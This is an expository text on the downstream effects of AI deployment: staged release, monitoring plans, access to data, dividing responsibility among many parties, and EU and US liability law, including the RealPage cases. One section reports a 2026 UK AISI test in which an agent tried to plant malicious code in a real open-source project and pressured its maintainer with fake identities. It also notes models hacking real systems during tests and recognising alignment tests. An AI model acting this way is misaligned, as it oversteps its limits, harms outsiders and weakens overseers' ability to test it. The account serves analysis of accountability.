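In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users or places first and expands access if nothing goes badly wrong. This lets assessors study real behaviour instead of relying on assumptions about it. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the full one in November. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Nine months with a weak model was too short to test for slower effects, such as changes in what people write on the web.

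Some effects are almost undetectable at a small scale. In the invented city where rent-setting software raised other tenants' rents by $12 a month at 60 percent adoption, the increase at 5 percent adoption is only $1, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in rents. Supplying the software to most landlords in a few cities would reveal more than supplying it to a few landlords in every city. Even then, an assessor could not safely extrapolate if the effect grows sharply past some threshold, as a moderators' queue does when submissions approach capacity.

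Staging also helps only if the developer can reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. An expert quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) called such models "impossible to retract". Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already changed, so each stage should last long enough for the slowest important effect to appear. This is hard for a company whose rivals release a new model every few months.

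### A monitoring plan

After release, monitoring can catch effects that the earlier methods missed, but only if somebody decides in advance what to measure and how to respond. A report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked how to set performance baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a response. One of the report's six categories of monitoring is "large-scale impacts", but the report covers only AI systems and the components they interact with directly. It leaves out broader economic and social indicators, so it is of limited help with rents or jobs.

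A plan for the rent-setting software could use as its indicator the average rent in cities where landlords use the software, minus the average in similar cities where they do not. The baseline would be the same difference in the two years before release. The threshold has to allow for chance. If chance alone typically changes the difference by $18, as it did with ten cities in each group, a threshold of $36 would give a false alarm only about 2 percent of the time, but it would miss a true effect of $24 about three times out of four. With 50 cities in each group, the typical chance difference is $8, and a threshold of $16 would detect the same effect about 84 percent of the time with no more false alarms.

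The supplier also agrees before release on what happens if the difference passes the threshold. It might agree to switch off automatic acceptance everywhere within 30 days and stop signing up new landlords until an outside economist has looked at the figures. Without such an agreement, the supplier will have a strong incentive to argue that the rise has some other cause, and it may take years to prove otherwise.

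Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A supplier that knows the threshold could expand first into cities where it expects rents to fall. Someone independent of the supplier should therefore choose the cities before the launch.

Other effects need different plans. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

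| Effect | Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Agreed action | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's software shuts people out of work | Share of people with ten applications whom it recommends for none | 4 percent, as at pymetrics | 6 percent | The vendor reassesses them with a different test | The vendor |
| Invented cases enter the law | A court's own orders that cite cases which do not exist | Zero | One | The court checks its other recent orders and all new ones | The court |
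| Moderators cannot keep up | Submissions as a share of what moderators can handle | 80 percent | 95 percent | The site adds moderators or limits submissions | The site |

In each of these cases, one organisation has the data and can act on it. The rent plan is harder to carry out because the supplier knows which buildings use its software, landlords have the leases, and government statisticians collect rents.

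### Who gets to see the data

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information used in monitoring: how companies build a model into their products and use it, what happens inside those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Developers hold much of the first kind, and deployers hold much of the second. The third is scattered, and much of it is never recorded.

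An auditor can find out how often a chatbot gives a bad answer to a particular question, but not how many people ask it. Estimating the harm takes both figures, because a 1 percent failure rate produces 50,000 bad answers if a question is asked five million times, and even a 100 percent failure rate produces none if nobody asks it. Developers already publish some usage data, but they choose what to release. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) proposes a public tool that would show what people ask chatbots about, as Google Trends does for searches.

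Marsh ran into this problem when studying chatbots during German state elections in 2024. The researchers asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often prompts contained certain election terms. Microsoft supplied some monthly counts, which rose from 2,000–4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. The counts showed growing interest but not what voters wanted to know, and the researchers could not refine their request after seeing them.

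In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. One group, at Stanford University, found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding can help in looking for downstream effects, but it does not show what happened to the other people affected by the work.

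Protecting users' privacy in this way makes errors hard to find. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive. The researchers can publish results that embarrass the company, but it can review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and people could disagree about what counts as confidential or accurate.

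Outside evaluators of the models themselves face similar conditions. In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the OpenAI chief executive's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Companies have legitimate secrets, but if a company can veto a finding, readers cannot tell whether a reassuring report is complete.

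*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls for standard, controlled access to companies' usage records and argues that researchers will probably need a safe harbour (legal protection for research done in good faith). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that companies' terms of use are much more specific about what ordinary users may do than about what researchers may do, which partly explains the need for a safe harbour.

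Other proposals avoid asking the companies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) would pool people's reports of their experiences with a system, which could reveal patterns in cases that look trivial individually. This could work well for chatbot users, but it would work badly for a tenant who doesn't know that software affected the rent. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI in official documents, and suggests repeating the analysis every month with the same sources and with selection rules published beforehand. Anyone can do this without a government's permission, but it measures officials' use of AI, not its effects on citizens.

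A panel of volunteers can provide more detail. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* describes a browser extension that has collected data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, as well as forthcoming data on their use of generative AI. The panel has 2,000 to 3,000 active members, which is enough to study common habits, but a harm that affects one person in a thousand would appear in only two or three members.

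For people who never use the system, the most useful disclosure may simply be where and when a company introduced it. A list of the buildings that use rent-setting software, with starting dates, would contain no private conversations or information about individual tenants. Economists could combine it with rent statistics that governments already collect, and compare neighbourhoods with and without the software before it spreads to all of them.

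## Who is responsible when many parties contribute?

Suppose economists established that rent-setting software raised a city's average rent by $24 a month. They would still not know who should be held responsible. A supplier wrote the software, hundreds of landlords used it, and the city may have made the increase larger by allowing too few new homes.

"Responsible" has several meanings. A person is causally responsible for a harm if their actions helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which usually requires that they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what might happen. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, a lifeguard has to rescue a swimmer whom someone else pushed in. Courts have their own rules about causation and liability,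 which may differ from all of these.

A clerk who accepts the software's rent recommendations on a manager's orders helps raise rents but hardly deserves blame. A housing regulator may have caused none of the increase and still have the clearest duty to act. A company that shows it deserves no blame may therefore still have a duty to act.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person did or failed to do. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish a minister for something no minister could have known about. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an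 official who objected to a policy the same as one who pushed it through.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, recount her argument that groups or organisations usually produce software, often with components from elsewhere. She also observed that software companies claimed strong property rights over their products while denying accountability, as far as they could, for the damage those products did. The number of contributors does not explain this combination, because a company with a single programmer could write the same terms into its licence.

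Sometimes one person is to blame, but outsiders cannot find out who, perhaps because a company kept no record of who decided to accept recommendations automatically. Better records would solve this. In other cases the records are complete, but forty people each made a small, reasonable decision. No investigation will find a single culprit, so the useful response is to decide who must check the combined result next time. Many downstream effects arise this way because each contributor sees only a small part of the affected market or dataset.

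### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a further problem, even with only one manufacturer and one user. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, its manufacturer may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody would then have enough control to deserve blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap". The simulated pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high are a good example, since nobody had programmed them to.

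*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI agents. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and may bring in other AI systems. A bank that tells an agent to reduce late payments may not foresee how the agent will treat a particular customer.

One reply is that people can close the gap by assigning duties in advance. Nobody can predict when a fire will start, but a building's owner has to install alarms and is to blame if there are none. A supplier of pricing software could likewise be required to test it against simulated competitors before selling it. A supplier that skipped the test would be to blame for that, even if it could not have predicted the prices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) points out that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities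 over a system's life, and that the way a developer releases a model can affect how policymakers should divide them. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot withdraw it later, so it should do more of its checking before release.

This reply does not cover cases where the supplier and the landlords carry out all their duties and rents still rise because of something nobody thought to test for. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case, but the tenants would still have lost money, so it would help to have decided beforehand who compensates them.

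Another weakness in Matthias's argument is that a company that can't predict how its system will behave usually knows that it can't. The company can be held responsible for choosing to release the system anyway, as it would be for any other risk it takes with other people's money. It is harder to hold someone responsible who had no such choice, like a clerk whose employer bought the software.

### Contribution, control, knowledge and benefit

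Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would keep primary responsibility, while developers and others would answer for the risks they shape. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such businesses, helped to fund the research, but the proposal would extend regulation to suppliers, so it doesn't simply serve Microsoft's interests. Responsibility could also depend on who benefits, because people often think that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs.

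If contributing to a harm were enough to make a party responsible, far too many parties would be responsible. The electricity company that powers RealPage's servers contributes to every rent the software recommends. Cobbe and colleagues would set aside suppliers who provide only supporting services, and they suggest paying less attention to parts of the chain that someone could replace without changing the outcome. These criteria sensibly exclude the electricity company, but the second, applied too strictly, would also excuse a software supplier whose rivals sell something equally harmful.

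Control shows who could have prevented a harm, but several parties may each control part of the process. RealPage decides whether its software can accept rent recommendations automatically, and a landlord decides whether to use that feature. Neither controls the city's rents. How a party came to lack control also matters. A developer that gave up the ability to switch off a harmful feature to save money shouldn't bear less responsibility for the harm.

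If companies were responsible only for effects they knew about, they would have a good reason not to study their products' effects. So we also have to ask what a reasonably careful party would have found out, which depends on its resources. A landlord with ten apartments cannot be expected to study a whole city's rents, but a supplier with data from thousands of buildings can do much more.

Benefiting from a harm is a poor reason to blame someone for it. A retired teacher, for example, may gain from higher rents because her pension fund owns shares in a property company she has never heard of. Benefiting is a better reason to make someone help pay for the harm, since otherwise some people keep the gains while others bear the loss.

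All four considerations support holding a dominant supplier of rent-setting software responsible. It contributes to the rents that every customer sets, controls the default settings, has the most data and earns fees from the product. A university group that published the underlying prediction method years earlier also contributed, but it had no control over the later product, little reason to expect the harm and no share of the profit. Contribution alone seems too weak a reason to blame the group.

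### Two cents a month

People often defend themselves by saying that the harm would have happened without them. In the invented city where 60,000 of 100,000 apartments came under a rent-setting tool, tenants in other buildings paid $12 more a month. Suppose that 600 landlords own the 60,000 apartments, with 100 each. If one of them gives up the tool, the average rent falls by 4 cents, and tenants in buildings that never used it save half of that:

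$12.00 − $11.98 = $0.02

Each landlord can truthfully say that their use of the tool costs such a tenant only two cents a month, too little to notice, but together the 600 landlords cost that tenant $12 a month.

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. If people were responsible only for the noticeable difference they make to each victim, none of these torturers would have done anything wrong.

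Parfit considered that absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. In a fuller version of this principle, each person also has to know what the acts do together and believe that enough others will join in. A landlord who thinks hardly anyone else uses the tool may therefore have an excuse, but a landlord who chose the supplier because most of the city's landlords use it does not.

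Other philosophers think we can reject the torturers' excuse without referring to sets of acts. They argue that if a thousand turns of a switch cause agony, at least some of the turns must make the pain worse, even if the victim cannot detect it at the time. This is plainly right in the rent case, because every tenant in the city really loses two cents. Together, these losses from one landlord's decision cost tenants about $2,000 a month, on top of the $2,000 that the tool adds directly to the rents of the landlord's own tenants.

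The two explanations differ when one party's withdrawal would change nothing, as could happen with the ten AI companies competing for memory chips. In that case, each company's order could be faulted only on an argument like Parfit's, which considers the ten companies together. Buying chips in an open market may not be wrong, so anyone making this argument would first need to show that the companies should avoid their combined effect.

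### Dividing a harm between three parties

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing what a group achieves together among its members, which also works for harm. We imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much harm each one adds when it joins. Each party's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders.

Suppose a developer's model has a flaw that lets strangers extract private records. Two deployers, A and B, each connect the model to the same patient database. One connection is enough to make all the records public, and a second leak adds no harm. The harm therefore requires the developer and at least one deployer.

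| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A |
| Developer, B, A | B |
| A, developer, B | Developer |
| A, B, developer | Developer |
| B, developer, A | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six possible orders of the three parties, so its share of responsibility is two-thirds. Each deployer completes it in one, so each has a share of one-sixth. If we asked only whether the harm would have happened without a given party, neither deployer would be held responsible, because the harm would still have happened through the other.

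The division is different for the rent-setting tool, where every additional landlord adds to the harm. Each landlord's use of the tool costs tenants $4,000 a month in total. This loss requires both the landlord and the supplier, so they share responsibility for it equally. The supplier is responsible for $1.2 million of the city's $2.4 million monthly loss, and each of the 600 landlords is responsible for $2,000.

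These shares depend on whom we include. In the case of the leaked records, suppose one company trained the flawed model and another supplied essential training data. With both counted separately, each has a share of five-twelfths, and the two deployers' shares fall from one-sixth to one-twelfth each, although nobody has behaved differently. Adding more deployers also reduces each deployer's share. With n deployers, any one of which is enough to cause the leak, the developer's share is:

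n ÷ (n + 1)

With nine deployers, the developer's share is 90 percent, and each deployer's is just over 1 percent. It would be strange if a hospital were less to blame for leaking its patients' records because eight others were equally careless.

The calculation also leaves out what people knew and why they acted. Suppose the developer discovered the flaw and warned both deployers not to connect the model to patient records. A ignored the warning, and B never received it because of a fault in its email system. The causal shares are still two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth, but A deserves most of the blame, B may deserve none, and the developer deserves little unless it should have found the flaw before release.

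Blame also does not have to add up to 100 percent. If two people knowingly leak the same patient records, each can be fully to blame. Compensation does have to add up to the patients' loss, so a Shapley division is more useful for dividing compensation than for judging conduct. Even then, a court or regulator might depart from it when one party acted much worse than the others.

### What firms in a supply chain can see

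Estimating these shares requires knowing who contributed what. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but often nothing further along the chain.

Universities have bought exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's facial recognition service. If the software fails to recognise a student's face, the university probably doesn't know how Amazon trained its model, and Amazon may not know that anyone is using the model to monitor exams. A proper risk assessment requires knowledge of both the model and how it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases no company has enough of both to assess the risk reliably.

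System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model, create a similar problem. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but cannot see the others'. A model developer might tell a chatbot to be brief, and a bank using it might tell it to mention a loan's benefits before its risks. A customer could then get an answer that leaves out the risks, even though neither instruction called for that.

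Outsiders often know even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack practices normal in other industries. A carmaker that discovers a faulty airbag can use batch numbers to find the affected cars, but a developer that discovers a flaw in a dataset may have no comparable list of the models and products that depend on it.

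Even people who could find out more may think that it is somebody else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers, researchers and others who build AI systems. Many acknowledged that AI could do harm but placed the responsibility elsewhere in the chain. One, who worked on a general method for improving models, compared himself to someone whose pipe-making equipment is used by a customer to produce gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, left the problem of biased output to the client who would eventually deploy a product. A technical lead closer to the customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with them, because it let him ignore certain social questions.

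Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without understanding the rest. Few large programs would exist without modularity, but it can also lead engineers to treat the people affected by their software as a detail for someone else to handle.

The interviews include exceptions. One engineer examined video a client had supplied for "object tracking" and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the system could report them for taking a break. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. She acted because she had looked at the data, which her colleagues may not have done. The study had only 27 participants, many recruited through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. It does show how everyone in a chain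 of well-meaning people can leave a harm for someone else to address.

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI providers could ask customers about their purposes, as banks do, and monitor how people use their services. Providers already count customers' requests to bill them. More monitoring would intrude on users' privacy and still reveal little about people further down the chain. But a provider that chose not to monitor has a weaker excuse than one that could not have known.

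Contracts are not a reliable guide to responsibility either. Large providers often give small customers standard, non-negotiable terms, so a contract may put responsibility on the party with the least bargaining power, even if another party is much better placed to prevent the harm.

### The July 2026 test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates these considerations. It involved an attempt at direct harm, but it is useful here because two of the main contributors have published detailed accounts of it. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer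 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The institute and Anthropic both contributed to the incident. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, which was common practice in such tests. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the project. But access alone did not produce the behaviour. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If the incident needed both the institute's set-up and Anthropic's model, a Shapley division assigns each organisation half of the responsibility.

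That division leaves open whether Anthropic trained its model less carefully than other developers did, since the other models may have been less capable of such an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's October study of the incident, later tested eight models in simulated settings and found that six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 had the most pronounced problems, but other developers' models had them too.

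The institute had the most immediate control. It could have restricted the agents' internet access or monitored them as they worked, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic trained the model, so it had the best chance of making the model respect unstated limits. Either organisation could probably have prevented the incident alone, so neither is excused by the other's failure to do so.

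It is harder to judge what each organisation should have known. The institute states that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This amounts to admitting that it should have foreseen more. Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report from 22 July about an OpenAI agent that had hacked another company's platform. The institute's agents began their unsanctioned actions three days later, on 25 July. The institute could not have redesigned its test in that time, but it could have disconnected it.

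Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that on 30 July it disclosed three other cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In each case, a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up had connected the models to the internet. The institute had stopped its runs two days before that disclosure. How much blame Anthropic deserves depends partly on when it learned of those cases and whether it could have warned other testers sooner.

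The accountability horizon limited the investigation as well. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this properly. Anthropic and the institute let a few researchers on both sides read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside the institute's study, so readers can compare accounts from two organisations that each had a reason to emphasise the other's part in the incident.

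Both organisations stood to benefit from the test, the institute by learning what advanced models can do, which serves the public, and Anthropic by getting outside scrutiny of its product. The maintainer had no part in the arrangement but had to deal with the malicious code. That is a good reason for the institute and Anthropic to share the cost of repairing the damage, whatever blame each deserves. The institute worked with the platform that hosted the project to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the people it had contacted.

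The organisations have also accepted duties for the future. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better test design. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made those changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about safe evaluation. The company later said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and it paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Pausing tests reduces the immediate danger, but new models receive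 less outside scrutiny in the meantime.

It is easier to check whether the institute has done its part, because an inspector can confirm that a test machine has no open connection to the internet. Newer Anthropic models made fewer such attacks in the institute's simulations, but they also recognised more often that they might be in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models had really improved. Until somebody can, testers have to assume, when they set up tests, that a model may misbehave, because otherwise the last safeguard is a maintainer who never agreed to take part.

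## How does the law assign responsibility, and what could fill the gaps?

A company can deserve blame for a harm and still not owe anyone compensation. To win an ordinary negligence case, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant had a legal duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. These rules work fairly well for car crashes, but badly when a hundred thousand people each suffer a small loss through a market.

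### Why courts struggle with diffuse harm

A tenant in the invented city might pay $12 a month more because landlords in other buildings use a rent-setting tool. The tool's supplier has never dealt with her, so it may have no duty towards her. She would have to show that the tool raised her rent, although her landlord doesn't use it and could attribute the increase to higher wages or a shortage of homes. Her claim would be worth $144 a year, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour.

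Her loss is also purely financial. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for "pure economic loss", a loss of money that does not result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1973 English case, a contractor's workers carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that the power cut had ruined and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for the lost profit on four batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off, although the same carelessness had caused that loss.

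Judges worry that one mistake could cause financial losses for more people than anyone could foresee or insure against. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "to an indeterminate class". This concern is a good reason to shield a contractor with a digger from liability, but a weaker reason to shield a supplier that knows how many apartments its software prices in a city.

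Causation is difficult to prove in individual cases even when the statistics are good. Suppose that 100 graduates in a town would have failed to find work anyway, and that AI adds another 19. The chance that AI kept any particular one of the 119 out of work is only 16 percent. A court that requires proof that AI more likely than not caused the loss would reject all 119 claims. If AI added 110 instead, the chance would be 52 percent, and a court that accepted statistical proof could compensate all 210, including the 100 who would have had no job anyway.

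US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks nevertheless think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Eastland also found few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the deployer pays when an AI agent does damage, even when it is clear who was harmed. Some legislators want to change the law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that House Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That could help people who never used a system, but a tenant with a purely financial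 loss would still have trouble recovering it unless the law also changed which losses courts compensate.

### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties before anyone suffers a loss. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of their duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include software for screening job applicants, but software for setting rents is not listed.

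The vendor of a job-screening tool, as its provider, has to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as its deployer, has to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and watch for problems. According to the law firm Freshfields, rejected applicants may also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. But an explanation from one employer would not tell an applicant that the same vendor's software had rejected them everywhere else.

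The European Commission's *Article 25* summarises the three ways a deployer can become a provider. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer could do the last by using a general chatbot to rank CVs, without writing any code. The original provider then no longer carries the provider's duties for that system, but it normally has to cooperate and share information. Companies can divide the duties differently by contract when the only change is the name on the product, as the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* shows. A large vendor could use this to push work onto a small customer.

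The law leaves a gap when companies adapt general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts one usually becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure that smaller modifications comply. A bank could greatly change a model's behaviour with far less computing power, and perhaps nobody would update its documentation. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on dividing duties and on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

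The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also delayed the duties for high-risk systems just before many of those duties were due to start. The law firm Steptoe gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (16 months later) for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, and 2 August 2028 (12 months later) for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the regulation also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

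Even when all of its duties apply, the AI Act will not itself entitle anyone to compensation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the money goes to public budgets, and an injured person has to find another law to claim under.

### The EU's product liability rules

One such law is the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Where several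 companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, which removes much of the problem of many hands.

These are large improvements for victims of direct harm. A patient injured by taking the wrong dose on a defective chatbot's advice could claim, but most victims of downstream effects could not. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive concerns damage to natural persons, so a court or a website with a heavier workload has no claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. That rules out claims for the tenant's $12, a translator's lost clients and a job applicant's rejection.

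The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims, which national laws sometimes allow for a wider range of losses. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that nobody excuses an exploding phone charger by calling it innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

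Kokalari's argument leaves out compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. But the charger example does not apply well to downstream effects, because when a charger explodes, it is clear whose product caused the harm. The withdrawn directive would have helped a claimant link a company's carelessness to its system's output. A tenant would still have had to show that a rent recommended for one building affected the rent in another.

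### RealPage and its customers

Competition law is better suited to higher prices because it recognises an overcharge as a loss. The Justice Department accused RealPage and six landlords of breaking the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Its case rested on each landlord's agreement with RealPage to share data and use its software, so it did not depend on a direct agreement among the landlords. The department also accused RealPage alone of monopolising the market for such software.

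In private US antitrust suits, each member of a conspiracy is also liable for the full damages, however small its part, and these can be three times the overcharge. In the invented city, tenants in the 60,000 apartments that use the tool pay an extra $32 a month, or $1.92 million in total. If those landlords had conspired, one with 100 apartments could in principle owe $5.76 million for each month of the conspiracy. This gives defendants a strong reason to settle even if they think they would probably win.

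Most of RealPage's customers in the renters' lawsuit did settle. *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms representing the renters, gives the total as $359.925 million from 41 defendants, with the court's final approval on 15 October 2026. Angeion Group's settlement website lists property companies among those settling but not RealPage, which also pays no damages under its federal settlement. Across these two settlements, the customers pay and RealPage changes its product. A Shapley division like the one described earlier would have assigned half of the harm to RealPage. According to Rico, RealPage maintains that its use of landlords' data led to lower rents.

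Under the federal settlement, a landlord who wants RealPage's software to accept recommendations automatically must set the conditions individually, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. The settlement also bars RealPage's existing models from distinguishing between areas smaller than a state. A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported the court's approval in May. Two large landlords have separate federal settlements. A judge approved Greystar's in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026), and LivCor's became final by July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties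 (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

People on opposite sides doubt that the federal settlement will change much. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objects that landlords can still fix prices with public data. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords they can carry on mostly as usual.

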